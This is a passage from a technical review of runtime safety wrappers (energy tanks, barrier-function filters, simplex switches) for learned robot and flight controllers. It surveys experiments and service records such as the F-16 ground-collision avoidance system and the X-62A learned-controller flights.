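The step-by-step policy got slightly further on average but finished less often. Huang and colleagues say that its erratic commands triggered the tank frequently, which made its movements hesitant. For the smoother policy, the tank acted mainly as a safety net. How much a tank hinders a policy therefore depends on the policy. Because both policies had a tank, this test does not show what the tank contributed.

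The paper reports that both policies exceeded the power budget 2 to 3 per cent of the time, although it also says that the tank reliably enforced the budget. Scaling the commands cannot fully control the measured power, which also depends on the force from the maze wall.

The wrapper also deducts energy from its budget whichever way power flows. Even when the motors absorb energy to slow the arm down, the budget shrinks, and the wrapper may weaken the braking force. Passivity does not require deducting absorbed energy, and an arm that needs to stop quickly would be better off without this deduction.

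### A generous budget on a small machine

Most tests of energy tanks around learned policies use robot arms that press on things or slide along them, so these tests are a poor guide to how a tank would work on a walking robot. Piccinelli and colleagues instead ran their real-world tests on a cart that had to swing a pole upright and balance it.

They measured how much energy a conventional swing-up controller used and set the budget to that amount, 312 joules. Lifting the 80-gram pole from hanging to upright takes only about 0.17 joules, and 312 joules could in principle accelerate the pole and its 150-gram cart to 52 metres per second. A budget based on measured consumption includes all the energy lost to friction, so it can be far larger than the amount that would be safe to release at once.

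In simulation, the policy trained with the energy constraint used less energy than an unconstrained policy or the conventional controller. On the real machine, all three eventually used up the whole energy budget. The team attributes the noisy force commands there to errors in their estimates of the machine's physical properties, especially its static friction. Both learned policies still balanced the pole, although neither brought the cart back to the centre. The constrained policy balanced it in under 3 seconds, compared with 5 for the conventional controller.

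Near the upright position, a separate linear controller took over from the policy and the tank stopped tracking energy. The tank's guarantee therefore covered the swing-up but not the balancing.

### Tanks around vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. These models are large and run more slowly than the loop that controls contact. They often issue several actions at a time, so a robot may still be following an old prediction after it has hit something.

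In *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026), such a model controls the motors only indirectly. The arm behaves at its contact port like a mass on a spring with a damper, and the model proposes the mass, damping and stiffness. A wrapper running 250 times a second checks each proposal and rejects any that is more than 0.3 seconds old.

Stiffening a stretched spring adds energy to it, so the wrapper charges the increase to a tank. If the stiffness rises by $\Delta K$ and the wrapper allows for a stretch of up to $\bar x$, the charge is

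$$\tfrac12\, \Delta K\, \bar x^2$$

before a safety factor of 1.2. Going from 500 to 1,500 newtons per metre with a 2-centimetre allowance therefore costs 0.2 joules, or 0.24 with the safety factor. Increases in the virtual mass incur a similar charge. If the tank cannot cover the whole change, the wrapper makes as much of it as the tank can pay for. Energy lost in the damper refills the tank, up to a cap.

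Cao and colleagues also add a separate force monitor that slows the arm when the sideways force reaches 15 newtons and stops it at 25 newtons.

The experiments also tested existing policies with and without a safety projection, which adjusts commands to fit the limits. The policies were OpenVLA, Octo and π0.5, which are general-purpose robot models, and Diffusion Policy and ACT, which learn by imitating demonstrations. A run counted as safe if it stayed within the force, torque and passivity limits.

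| Policy | Success without projection | Success with | Safe runs without | Safe runs with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0.8% | 73.1% | 82.7% |
| Octo | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.4% | 1.4% | 99.3% | 100% |
| ACT | 6.9% | 8.3% | 100% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 26.4% | 26.4% | 87.5% | 95.8% |

The projection did not reduce any policy's success rate, and it made the two least safe policies safer. But OpenVLA still exceeded the limits in about one run in six with the projection. Octo never exceeded them, but this means little because it never completed the task. In the same comparison as the last four policies, the full system succeeded in 73.6 per cent of runs and stayed within the limits in all of them.

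### What a count of zero violations means

Cao and colleagues also fed their wrapper 1,000 adversarial proposals and found no passivity violations, compared with a violation rate of 50.5 per cent without the projection. A violation means failing an inequality that relates the damping to the change in mass, and the projection adjusts every proposal until it satisfies that inequality. The result confirms that the code does what it should, but the test did not measure energy at a real robot's hand.

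A comparison on a simulated connector task, with 192 trials per controller, has a related problem. No controller violated passivity, not even a fixed one with no tank, so this measure could not distinguish them. The full system inserted the connector in 61 trials, a conventional energy tank in 50 and a passivity observer in 48. Differences of this size could easily be chance. The full system also broke the safety limits in nine trials, compared with one for the conventional tank.

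The results on a real arm were clearer. In 30 trials each, the full system inserted the connector 27 times, the conventional energy tank 18 times, and a shielded controller without the model's analysis of the scene 11 times. The shield alone therefore does not explain the full system's success. No trial reached even the warning level for force, so these runs did not test whether the force monitor could prevent a dangerous push.

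The team then tried a harder job, plugging in an electric-vehicle charger. The full system succeeded in 17 of 30 trials, and π0.5 succeeded in 4.

### Energy from a moving target

*Compliance for Free* (2026) puts an energy tank around an imitation policy on a real Franka arm. The policy chooses a target position and a stiffness, and replans about 10 times a second. Successive plans do not always match up, and a sudden jump in stiffness between them can make the arm buzz or trigger a protective stop. The design therefore limits changes in stiffness to about 35 per cent in a tenth of a second. Increases in stiffness also draw energy from the tank, which starts with 1 joule and can hold 5. Decreases are always allowed.

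*Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) points out that accounting only for changes in stiffness misses the energy a policy can supply by moving the target. Suppose the arm behaves like an unstretched spring with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre. If the policy suddenly moves the target 5 centimetres away, the spring gains 0.375 joules, although its stiffness has not changed.

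The tank in *PaCo-VLA* does not account for this, because its theorem uses position and velocity measured relative to the target. Zanella's tank does count the resulting work, because it sums all the work the motors do. Two energy tanks can therefore provide different guarantees, so a designer needs to check which energy flows each one counts.

Some recent designs manage energy without a runtime budget. The retuning paper uses recorded demonstrations to choose fixed controller gains before deployment. *Energy-Regularized Imitation Learning for Force- and Work-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2026) adds an energy term to the training objective and reports a modest reduction in energy. Neither method can stop a policy that starts to use too much energy in an unfamiliar situation.

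Tanks can also perform worse on hardware than in theory. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) compares a tank and a time-domain passivity controller, the type that Hannaford and Ryu introduced, with a new method that limits how far the virtual spring can stretch. In an impact test, the tank violated passivity by 1.17 joules and the passivity controller by 1.01, both considerably more than the new method. The tank also chattered when a person pushed against the spring. These results come from a paper written to promote the new method, and they don't include a learned policy, but a network that keeps changing the stiffness would put similar demands on a tank.

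## Experiments comparing filters, switches and shields

Barrier filters, shields and simplex switches all keep the plant inside a safe set, so researchers can swap one for another on the same task. Experiments can show whether a controller trained with a wrapper still works without it, how often the wrapper intervenes and whether its safety guarantee holds on a real machine.

### Training behind a wrapper, then removing it

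A robot that learns by trial and error can damage itself, so engineers may want the wrapper on during training, but the controller may learn to rely on it. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers to find out how often this happens. They had tried to replicate earlier papers on safe reinforcement learning and found comparisons that favoured the new method, for example by giving it easier starting positions. When they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. Their own study used the same conditions for every variant and repeated each with 10 random seeds.

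The main task was a simulated spacecraft docking. The spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and had to get within 20 metres of it while moving slower than 0.2 metres per second. A speed limit, about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres, tightened as the spacecraft approached. The team tested a simplex switch and a barrier filter, each in two versions. The explicit version used a safe set defined in advance, and the implicit version simulated a backup controller at each step. After training, they ran each controller 100 times with the wrapper and 100 times without it.

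The table gives results for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning algorithm, with a small penalty during training whenever the wrapper intervened. "Speeding" is the average number of time steps per run on which the unwrapped spacecraft broke the speed limit.

| Wrapper during training | 2D: docked with / without wrapper | 2D: speeding without wrapper | 3D: docked with / without wrapper | 3D: speeding without wrapper |
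|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 88% / 89% | 1.2 | 94% / 93% | 1.0 |
| Implicit simplex | 73% / 46% | 148 | 89% / 92% | 1.2 |
| Explicit filter | 93% / 80% | 153 | 89% / 89% | 6.0 |
| Implicit filter | 95% / 77% | 156 | 3% / 0% | 78 |

Controllers trained behind the explicit simplex switch did just as well without it, but in two dimensions, those trained behind the other three wrappers came to depend on them. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a wrapper always risks creating this dependence, and that the random seed partly determines whether it develops.

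They recommend the explicit simplex switch for training because it intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the controller free to explore. A filter starts correcting earlier. But the implicit switch also intervenes at the last moment and still produced dependence in two dimensions, so timing cannot be the whole explanation.

The docking rates are also noisy. Each batch of runs included controllers trained without a wrapper and penalised for speeding. When the team tested these in two dimensions, also without a wrapper, the controllers docked in 68, 69, 76 or 93 per cent of runs, depending on the batch. Since the rates varied this much with no wrapper involved, a gap of 20 points between two wrappers may mean little. The differences in speeding in two dimensions are far too large to dismiss as noise.

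Docking rates can also fail to show that a controller depends on the switch. Controllers trained in two dimensions behind the explicit switch, without the intervention penalty, docked in 85 per cent of runs with the switch on and 83 per cent with it off. But with it off, they broke the speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps. Even with the switch on, their average score was −22.5. Under the published reward scheme, only frequent speeding lowers the score that much, so the switch may have let the spacecraft go slightly over the limit.

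In another variant, the training program recorded the wrapper's command as if the controller had chosen it. PPO controllers trained this way almost never docked, even with the wrapper on. On a simpler task, balancing a pendulum with an implicit switch as the wrapper, they kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the wrapper on and for 65 steps on average with it off. The other PPO controllers balanced the pendulum equally well with the wrapper on or off.

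The team also tried a second algorithm, soft actor-critic, but it rarely learned to dock in any set-up, so the docking experiments provide little evidence about it. They found that penalising speeding and using no wrapper was the most reliable way to train a good controller. A wrapper during training is therefore mainly useful where unsafe exploration would do real damage.

### How often the wrappers intervened

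The controllers trained without a wrapper also allow a fairer comparison of how often each design intervenes, because they had not adapted to any of them. In two dimensions, the controllers penalised for speeding broke the limit about once per run when no wrapper was used. With these controllers, both simplex switches intervened about once per run, while the barrier filters intervened about 135 times in runs of 750 to 800 steps. A filter trims commands before the plant reaches the edge of the safe set, so most of its interventions do not correspond to a violation that would otherwise have happened.

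The implicit filter did much worse. In three dimensions, it intervened at every step. Controllers trained without it docked in 80 per cent of runs when tested without it, but in only 3 per cent when it was added. The filter itself was preventing docking, probably because of a fault in its design or code, so its results in the table are poor evidence about training with filters in general.

### Replacing, projecting or masking a command

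Hamilton and colleagues changed the safe set along with the type of wrapper, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, kept the safe set the same and changed only the method of intervention:

- Replacement swaps an unsafe command for a safe one that need not resemble it. Simplex switches and many shields do this.
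- Projection applies the safe command closest to the nominal one, as a CBF filter does.
- Masking lets the controller choose only from safe commands, like a shield that supplies a list of permitted actions.

The experiments tested the methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane and had to hover despite random disturbances. They used five variants of learning algorithms, with ten seeds each. All the wrapped controllers stayed safe throughout training, while unwrapped ones still broke the limits after their learning had levelled off.

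On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe commands with randomly chosen safe ones earned the highest average reward of the three methods and intervened much less often than projection. Adding a penalty for interventions improved both methods, which then earned more than the average unwrapped controller.

Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projection tends to place the command at the edge of the safe range, which leaves fewer safe commands at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, there may be almost none left. Small numerical errors can then make the optimisation unsolvable, so the wrapper needs a fallback. Based on this experience, they recommend projection only to designers who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

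This finding does not apply to every CBF filter. The projection in the experiment only had to keep the next state inside the safe set. A barrier condition with a low rate also limits how quickly the plant approaches the edge of that set, which would preserve some of the lost margin. The team did not test such a condition.

The comparison also put masking at a disadvantage. The team had to invent a version for continuous commands, which excluded some safe commands unless the safe commands formed a box centred in the full range. Masking did well when the controller chose from a short list of actions, which is how most shields work. Both tasks also involved balancing around a fixed point, where the safest command is often also the best one for the task.

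In both studies, penalising interventions during training usually helped, and recording the wrapper's command as the controller's own choice often hurt. Krasowski and colleagues found that the latter harmed controllers trained with replacement, especially under PPO, but helped those trained with projection.

### What projection hides from the learner

If a filter limits a force to 1 newton, commands of 1.5 and 5 newtons both become 1 newton and earn the same reward. The controller therefore cannot learn from the reward that 1.5 was closer to being right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. With several command variables, the filter gives the same safe command for all unsafe commands that lie perpendicularly outward from a given point on the edge of the safe range.

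The form of the problem depends on where the designer puts the filter during training. If the filter is treated as part of the environment, the learning algorithm does not account for it. Many algorithms train a critic, a second network that predicts future reward, and adjust the controller in the direction that the critic predicts will increase that reward. An accurate critic would predict the same reward for all forces beyond 1 newton, so it would give no direction for adjustment there. Real critics are inaccurate, and their errors can produce a slope that happens to improve the controller.

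If the filter counts as part of the controller, the algorithm differentiates through it. In the example, the filter is $\Phi(u) = \min(u, 1)$, so

$$\frac{d\Phi}{du} = 0 \quad \text{for } u > 1$$

and the learning signal disappears however good or bad the critic is.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same best achievable performance. Every training update is also identical for one family of algorithms, in which the controller samples commands from a learned distribution and the critic rates only states. The arrangements differ for controllers that always give the same command in the same state.

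The experiments used a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a point that had to steer around obstacles, with seven training runs for each set-up. With the deterministic algorithm, treating the filter as part of the environment and putting it inside the controller worked about equally well on the pendulum. On the other three tasks, treating it as part of the environment worked better, and several runs with the filter inside the controller failed to converge.

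Penalties can repair this. The usual one is proportional to the squared distance between the nominal command $u$ and the filtered command:

$$w\,\|u - \Phi(u)\|^2$$

In the example, the penalty for requesting 5 newtons is now 64 times the penalty for requesting 1.5, so the controller learns which way to change its request. A fixed penalty per intervention would be the same for both requests.

When the filter is inside the controller, designers can add this penalty directly to the training objective. But the penalty falls to zero once the command reaches the edge of the safe range, so it cannot push the command further inside. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts future penalties. This critic can push the command further inside if a command at the edge would lead to more interventions later.

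The second critic worked better on the two balancing tasks and the energy system, and the direct penalty worked better among obstacles, where the best route ran along the edge of the safe region. With the better of these two repairs, putting the filter inside the controller matched or beat the penalised version of the other arrangement on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The main comparison uses the best of four penalty weights for each method, so a designer who cannot try several should expect somewhat worse results. On the pendulum, a large weight made some controllers much worse.

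Aliasing probably does not explain why replacement beat projection in 2022. Replacement hides at least as much about the differences between unsafe commands, since in a given state it swaps them all for the same backup command or for a random draw from the same distribution. Unlike projection, though, replacement usually changes the outcome abruptly at the edge of the safe range, and the learner can detect that jump.

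### A switch for a power grid

A simplex switch must hand control to the backup controller before the plant becomes unsafe, but switching earlier than necessary makes less use of the learned controller. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the switching point automatically from a barrier certificate, a function $h$ of the state that proves the plant will stay safe if the backup takes over while $h$ is positive.

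At each step, the monitor predicts $h$ one control period $\eta$ ahead, assuming that the plant carries out the nominal command:

$$\hat h = h + \dot h\,\eta + \tfrac12 \ddot h\,\eta^2 + \dots$$

The series stops after a chosen number of terms. Designers calculate in advance the largest error $\lambda$ that this truncation can cause within the plant's normal operating range. The monitor switches to the backup if $\hat h - \lambda \le 0$. It also switches if the plant might leave the operating range during the step, because the error bound would no longer apply.

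For the mass and wall described earlier, with $h = -2x - v^2$, full push gives $\dot h = -4v$ and $\ddot h = -4$, and all higher derivatives are zero. With ten checks a second, the monitor calculates $\hat h = 0.08$ at 1.3 seconds and accepts the command. At 1.4 seconds it calculates −0.5 and switches, at the same time as the earlier simplex monitor.

The proof has a small gap because it treats the prediction for the end of the period as a lower limit on $h$ throughout the period, but $h$ could dip below zero and recover in between. The experiments used a 3.2-millisecond period, so any such dip would be very short.

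Damare and colleagues applied the method to a simulated microgrid, a small local power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the solar panels' output voltage, which had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts. The backup was a conventional voltage controller.

To measure how early the switch acted, they replaced the learned controller with a dummy that steadily raised the voltage. Over 100 runs, the switch acted at 492.1 volts on average, 0.46 per cent below the limit of 494.4 and about three control periods, or 9 milliseconds, before a violation. The 2.3-volt margin is about a sixth of the 14.4 volts between the target and the limit. The test covered only the simplest of the three network layouts, with the solar panels connected to the main grid.

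The neural network brought the voltage to its target in 68 to 81 milliseconds, depending on the layout, compared with 102 to 116 for the backup. It never triggered the switch in those runs, so they show how much faster the network is but do not test the wrapper.

Damare and colleagues also attacked the network by searching for small changes to its input that would make it issue a dangerous command. Even the most successful search produced such inputs only 0.008 per cent of the time, and they report that the switch kept the system safe. This follows from the theorem, which holds for any command the network issues. But the theorem assumes that the monitor knows the true state, so an attacker who could falsify the monitor's measurements might defeat the switch.

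The network ran on a computer off campus, and a round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the control period, so each command arrived one period late. The delay could make control worse, but it does not affect the safety argument, because the monitor checks each command against the current state when the command arrives.

### A delivery robot with two backups

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, compared four kinds of wrapper by the strength of their guarantees, how much they restrict the controller, their computing cost and the effort needed to certify them:

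- CBF filters can keep the plant in its safe set, but finding a valid barrier is hard, the optimisation may have no solution, and the filter may chatter near the edge.
- Blending mixes the learned and backup commands in proportions that depend on the state. The handover is smooth, but the two commands can cancel out, and proving the mixture safe is difficult.
- Online reachability calculates every state the plant might reach. It can adapt to current conditions, but may not finish in time.
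- Simplex needs little computing while the plant runs, but it intervenes too early if designers have underestimated the region from which the backup can recover.

This part of the paper is a literature review. The team built and tested only a simplex switch, so their trials provide no evidence that it outperforms the other three methods.

Their switch reduces unnecessary interventions in two ways. The states from which a robot can recover depend on how sharply its path bends, so the designers compute a separate recoverable region for each range of curvature, which takes about 100 minutes per backup controller on a laptop. At runtime, the monitor uses only the regions for the curvatures the robot may meet during a recovery. It can also choose between two backup controllers, one that recovers from a wider range of states and one that drives faster.

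Jäger and colleagues tested the switch on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They first ran 4,000 simulations using the same equations as the proof, and made the main controller steer the wrong way for three seconds in each. Looking one control period (50 milliseconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit in every simulation, with a largest deviation of 0.98 metres. Using two backups let the main controller drift 3 to 5 centimetres further on average before the switch acted.

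The real robot did not match the equations, which leave out wheel slip and motor delays. The table combines the circular-path trials for each backup alone and for the pair. The look-ahead is how far ahead the monitor predicts the effect of the main controller's command before checking whether a backup could recover.

| Look-ahead | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
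|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The theorem required only the shortest look-ahead, but the real robot needed a margin to stay safe, which the team found by trial and error. The pair of backups made the switch less restrictive in simulation, but it needed more margin on the robot, where it was involved in all three violations at half a second. The team suggests adding slip and delay to the model so that designers can calculate the margin.

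Next, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver controlled the robot on an urban route. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path in all three runs. The switch intervened about once per run, for 1.05 seconds at most, not counting activations at the start and end of the route. This is a mild test, since the team reports no run without the wrapper and the network might have stayed within a metre by itself.

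### Computing time

Over 81,749 decisions in the circular trials, the robot's monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, both well within the 50-millisecond control period. But the worst case is almost 150 times the average, and a longer delay could still occur. Jäger and colleagues say a formal timing analysis is needed. The monitor also ran on an Intel Core i7, which is much faster than the chips in many small robots.

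The filter that Wabersich and colleagues ran on an electric motor drive took at most 0.028 milliseconds, the same as this simplex switch's average. A filter's optimisation can therefore clearly be fast enough for some demanding machines, but the plants and processors differ too much for these times to show whether simplex or a CBF filter is faster.

Jäger and colleagues also warn that a filter may have to solve a much harder, non-convex problem if the plant's equations are not affine in the command. But their robot's equations are affine in forward speed and turning rate, so a CBF filter for it could use an ordinary quadratic program, and the team could have included one in the trials.

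### Do barrier filters chatter?

Jäger and colleagues write that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn a filter's constraint on and off rapidly, which makes commands jerky and wears out actuators. They did not measure this. They cite a paper by Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig on filters that become inactive because designers made a wrong assumption about how the command affects the barrier.

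Turning a constraint on and off need not make the command jump. In the closed-form filter described earlier, the size of the correction is proportional to $\max\{0, -\Psi\}$, where $\Psi$ is the amount by which the nominal command satisfies the barrier condition. The correction therefore starts from zero and grows steadily. Designers can also round off the corner where it begins by using

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta\Psi}\right)$$

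in place of the maximum, with $\beta$ a positive constant. This expression is always slightly larger than the maximum, so the barrier condition still holds if the actuators can deliver the extra correction. The filter then makes a tiny correction even when none is necessary. A closed-form filter also avoids solving an optimisation problem at each step.

Measurement noise can still make such a filter jittery. For the mass and wall, a 1 millimetre error in the measured position changes the filter's force limit by 0.003 newtons when the mass moves at 0.32 metres per second, and by 0.1 newtons at 1 centimetre per second. With a simplex switch that returns control immediately, the same error can flip the decision and change the force by the full 2 newtons. The delivery robot's switch avoids this by returning control only when the robot is well inside a region where the backup is stable.

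Some filters do produce jerky commands, but that isn't a general reason to prefer simplex. In the two-mass example analysed by Lawan and colleagues, a badly chosen rate made the filter switch on and off repeatedly without any noise. To compare a filter with simplex on a particular machine, engineers would need to run both with the same sensor noise and measure how much the commands vary. Hamilton and colleagues counted interventions, which doesn't measure this variation, because a filter can intervene for a hundred steps in a row without the command jerking.

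### The missing energy wrapper

None of these five studies includes an energy tank or a passivity controller. The connector trials by Cao and colleagues compared an energy tank with a passivity observer, but both limit energy. The mass-and-wall calculation covers all four kinds of wrapper, but it models only one moving part, with perfect sensors and no learning.

The tasks partly explain the gap. Docking, hovering and voltage control involve no deliberate contact, so an energy limit would add little protection. Researchers usually test energy tanks on doors, mazes and connectors, where contact is hard to model well enough for a shield or a barrier filter. A fair comparison needs a task that suits both kinds of method, such as an arm that has to press on a surface without entering a forbidden zone beside it.

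Without such an experiment, designers can't tell how much each wrapper reduces task performance for the same reduction in impact energy. A barrier that caps kinetic energy might do as well as a tank while interrupting the task less often, or errors in its model of the arm might cancel that advantage. Designers also don't know whether controllers come to depend on a tank, as some did on the filters and switches.

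## The record of wrappers in service

Aircraft and cars have carried runtime wrappers for years, and astronauts have used them to control robots from orbit. The wrappers' service records cover what short experiments miss, such as rare emergencies, maintenance and whether people leave the wrapper switched on. But the wrapped controller has nearly always been a person or conventional software. The best-documented flights of learned controllers were tests, with a human ready to take over.

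### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a simplex switch whose main controller is the pilot. It is meant to prevent pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, which accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, announced that the US Air Force would begin fielding it on F-16s that autumn as part of a software update.

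The system uses navigation data, a digital terrain map and the aircraft's known performance to predict the path of a recovery. When that path plus a safety buffer meets the terrain, the system starts the roll and 5 g pull-up.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder. At the average rate of the dive, the aircraft would have fallen another 3,000 feet in just over three seconds, so he probably would not have recovered in time without Auto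 GCAS.

Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016) reports that the rescue of an unconscious F-16 pilot was considered Auto-GCAS's fourth confirmed save. Air Force Magazine reports that the first came within four months of fielding, when the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing dive. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. These totals are undated, so it is unclear which is the most recent.

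Deciding what counts as a save also takes judgement. Popular Science describes two incidents over Nevada in which pilots lost consciousness and the system activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft. The Air Force Safety Center still credited the system with saving their lives, which is reasonable but can't be verified, because nobody can rerun the flights without the wrapper.

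AFRL and Lockheed Martin each report how many crashes the system prevented, but not how many it failed to prevent. AFRL says that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, but the reported saves cannot confirm that figure. Even if the system had faced exactly 12 imminent crashes and prevented them all, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 78 per cent.

A comparison of crash rates would be stronger evidence. For several years the Air Force flew newer F-16s with the system and older Block 30 F-16s without it. The comparison would still not be a controlled experiment, because the two groups may have flown different missions.

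### Keeping the pilots from switching it off

The designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to interfere, and then to prevent collisions. They ranked preventing collisions last because pilots can turn the system off. In a psychological study of the system's development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated the timing of each recovery and their anxiety. The designers used these results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system starts its recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention does not count as a nuisance. In a dive as fast as the student's,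 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 1,350 feet.

That limit depends on human caution. A learned controller has no comfort threshold, and if its training rewards low flying, it may routinely fly closer to the ground than a person would. The same switch might then interrupt it often. The emergencies on record also involve pilots who were unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. A faulty network could keep issuing dangerous commands in situations that no pilot would create. Wrappers in service have hardly been tested against such commands, although the simplex proof covers them.

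Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection. Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, at excessively high angles of attack and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Without the last rule, the wrapper could itself cause a crash, for example by rolling the aircraft upside down and pulling it into the ground because of a faulty navigation unit. A crash in any of these conditions would not be a malfunction of Auto GCAS, so a list of malfunctions would leave it out.

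The equipment also needs upkeep for as long as the aircraft flies. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician working on the system's components at a New Mexico base in March 2026.

### Terrain maps and traffic

Auto GCAS solves an easier problem than a similar wrapper on a car, because the ground does not move and engineers can map it in advance, whereas a car's wrapper has to detect other vehicles and pedestrians. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that in a self-driving car, interpreting sensor data is harder and more error-prone than choosing the controls. A simplex switch that relies on the main perception software therefore depends on some of the car's least trustworthy code.

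They want a monitor that engineers can verify, that intervenes only when necessary and that prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor on a self-driving car cannot meet all three requirements. In snow, for example, a simple laser-based monitor either brakes for snowflakes or ignores so many reflections that it may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle would be hard to verify.

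Many cars have automatic emergency braking, which uses radar to detect when the vehicle ahead is dangerously close. It is useful, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision. Because it is only a partial safeguard, its service record provides little evidence about the guarantee that a simplex proof offers.

### The Boeing 777's backup modes

Jackson and colleagues give the Boeing 777 as an example of an airliner with a simplex-like design. In their account, a complex controller flies the aircraft while a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the earlier design's limits. They cite a 1998 paper by Y. C. Yeh.

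*Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a chapter by a Boeing engineer, describes the 777's three main flight computers, each with three computing channels. All nine channels calculate the same control laws and compare their results. This catches a faulty channel, but comparison alone cannot catch a mistake in the laws themselves.

The flight controls have three modes:

- In normal mode, the computers provide every function, including protection against stalls, excessive speed and steep banking.
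- In secondary mode, the computers still command the control surfaces, but the protection functions are off. The system enters this mode after enough equipment failures, such as the loss of all air data.
- In direct mode, simpler electronics carry out the pilot's commands without the main computers. The system enters this mode if all three computers fail, and the pilot can also select it with a switch.

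The system therefore changes mode automatically based on the health of its equipment, without predicting whether the aircraft is about to leave a region from which a backup could recover. Its backup modes also offer less protection than the normal one. Even in normal mode, the protections only discourage the pilot from exceeding limits. Near the bank limit, for instance, the control wheel becomes harder to turn, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed the limit.

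The 777 is therefore good evidence for redundancy and planned fallback, but weak evidence for simplex as control engineers define it. Its closest match to simplex is the manual switch, with the pilot as the monitor. Airbus airliners also have fallback modes. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* lists normal, alternate and direct laws, plus a mechanical backup.

In 1992 Boeing flight-tested the 777's new control laws on a modified 757, using a more simplex-like arrangement. The first officer's controls used the new laws, while the captain's stayed connected to the 757's ordinary mechanical system.

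The 777's maintenance rules also limit how long an airline may keep using a system that has lost some of its protection, which the proofs don't cover. The airline may fly passengers for 10 days with two of the nine channels out of service, provided they are in different computers, and for one day with a whole computer out. Operators of a wrapped learned controller would need similar rules for the wrapper's sensors and processors.

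### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight controls. In late 2022 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began flying it with learned controllers. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the controllers had learned to dogfight in billions of simulations. In September 2023 one of the controllers flew the X-62A against a human pilot in another F-16.

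According to The Air Current, the wrapper dates from the 1990s, and the engineers left it alone when they upgraded the aircraft's computers. It monitors more than 200 limits. As the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that just after a trip things still look as if they are getting worse, before they slowly improve. He also said every test flight carried no more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight.

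This is the closest real example of a simplex switch around a learned controller, and the conditions were demanding. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. But the final backup was a trained pilot, so the flights do not show how well an automatic backup would work alone.

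AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. Even if no pilot had needed to take over on any of the programme's 21 test flights, the true rate of takeovers could still be as high as 13 per cent of flights. It is also unclear how often the automatic trips acted across the programme. Officials classified the outcome of the first dogfights, so outsiders cannot judge how much the limits affected performance.

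The X-62A teams also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so no single version of the controllers built up much of a record. Jackson and colleagues describe the same problem with self-driving cars. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers would take 275 million miles of driving, and any change to the code invalidates the count. The X-62A's safety trips stayed the same, so evidence about them could accumulate.

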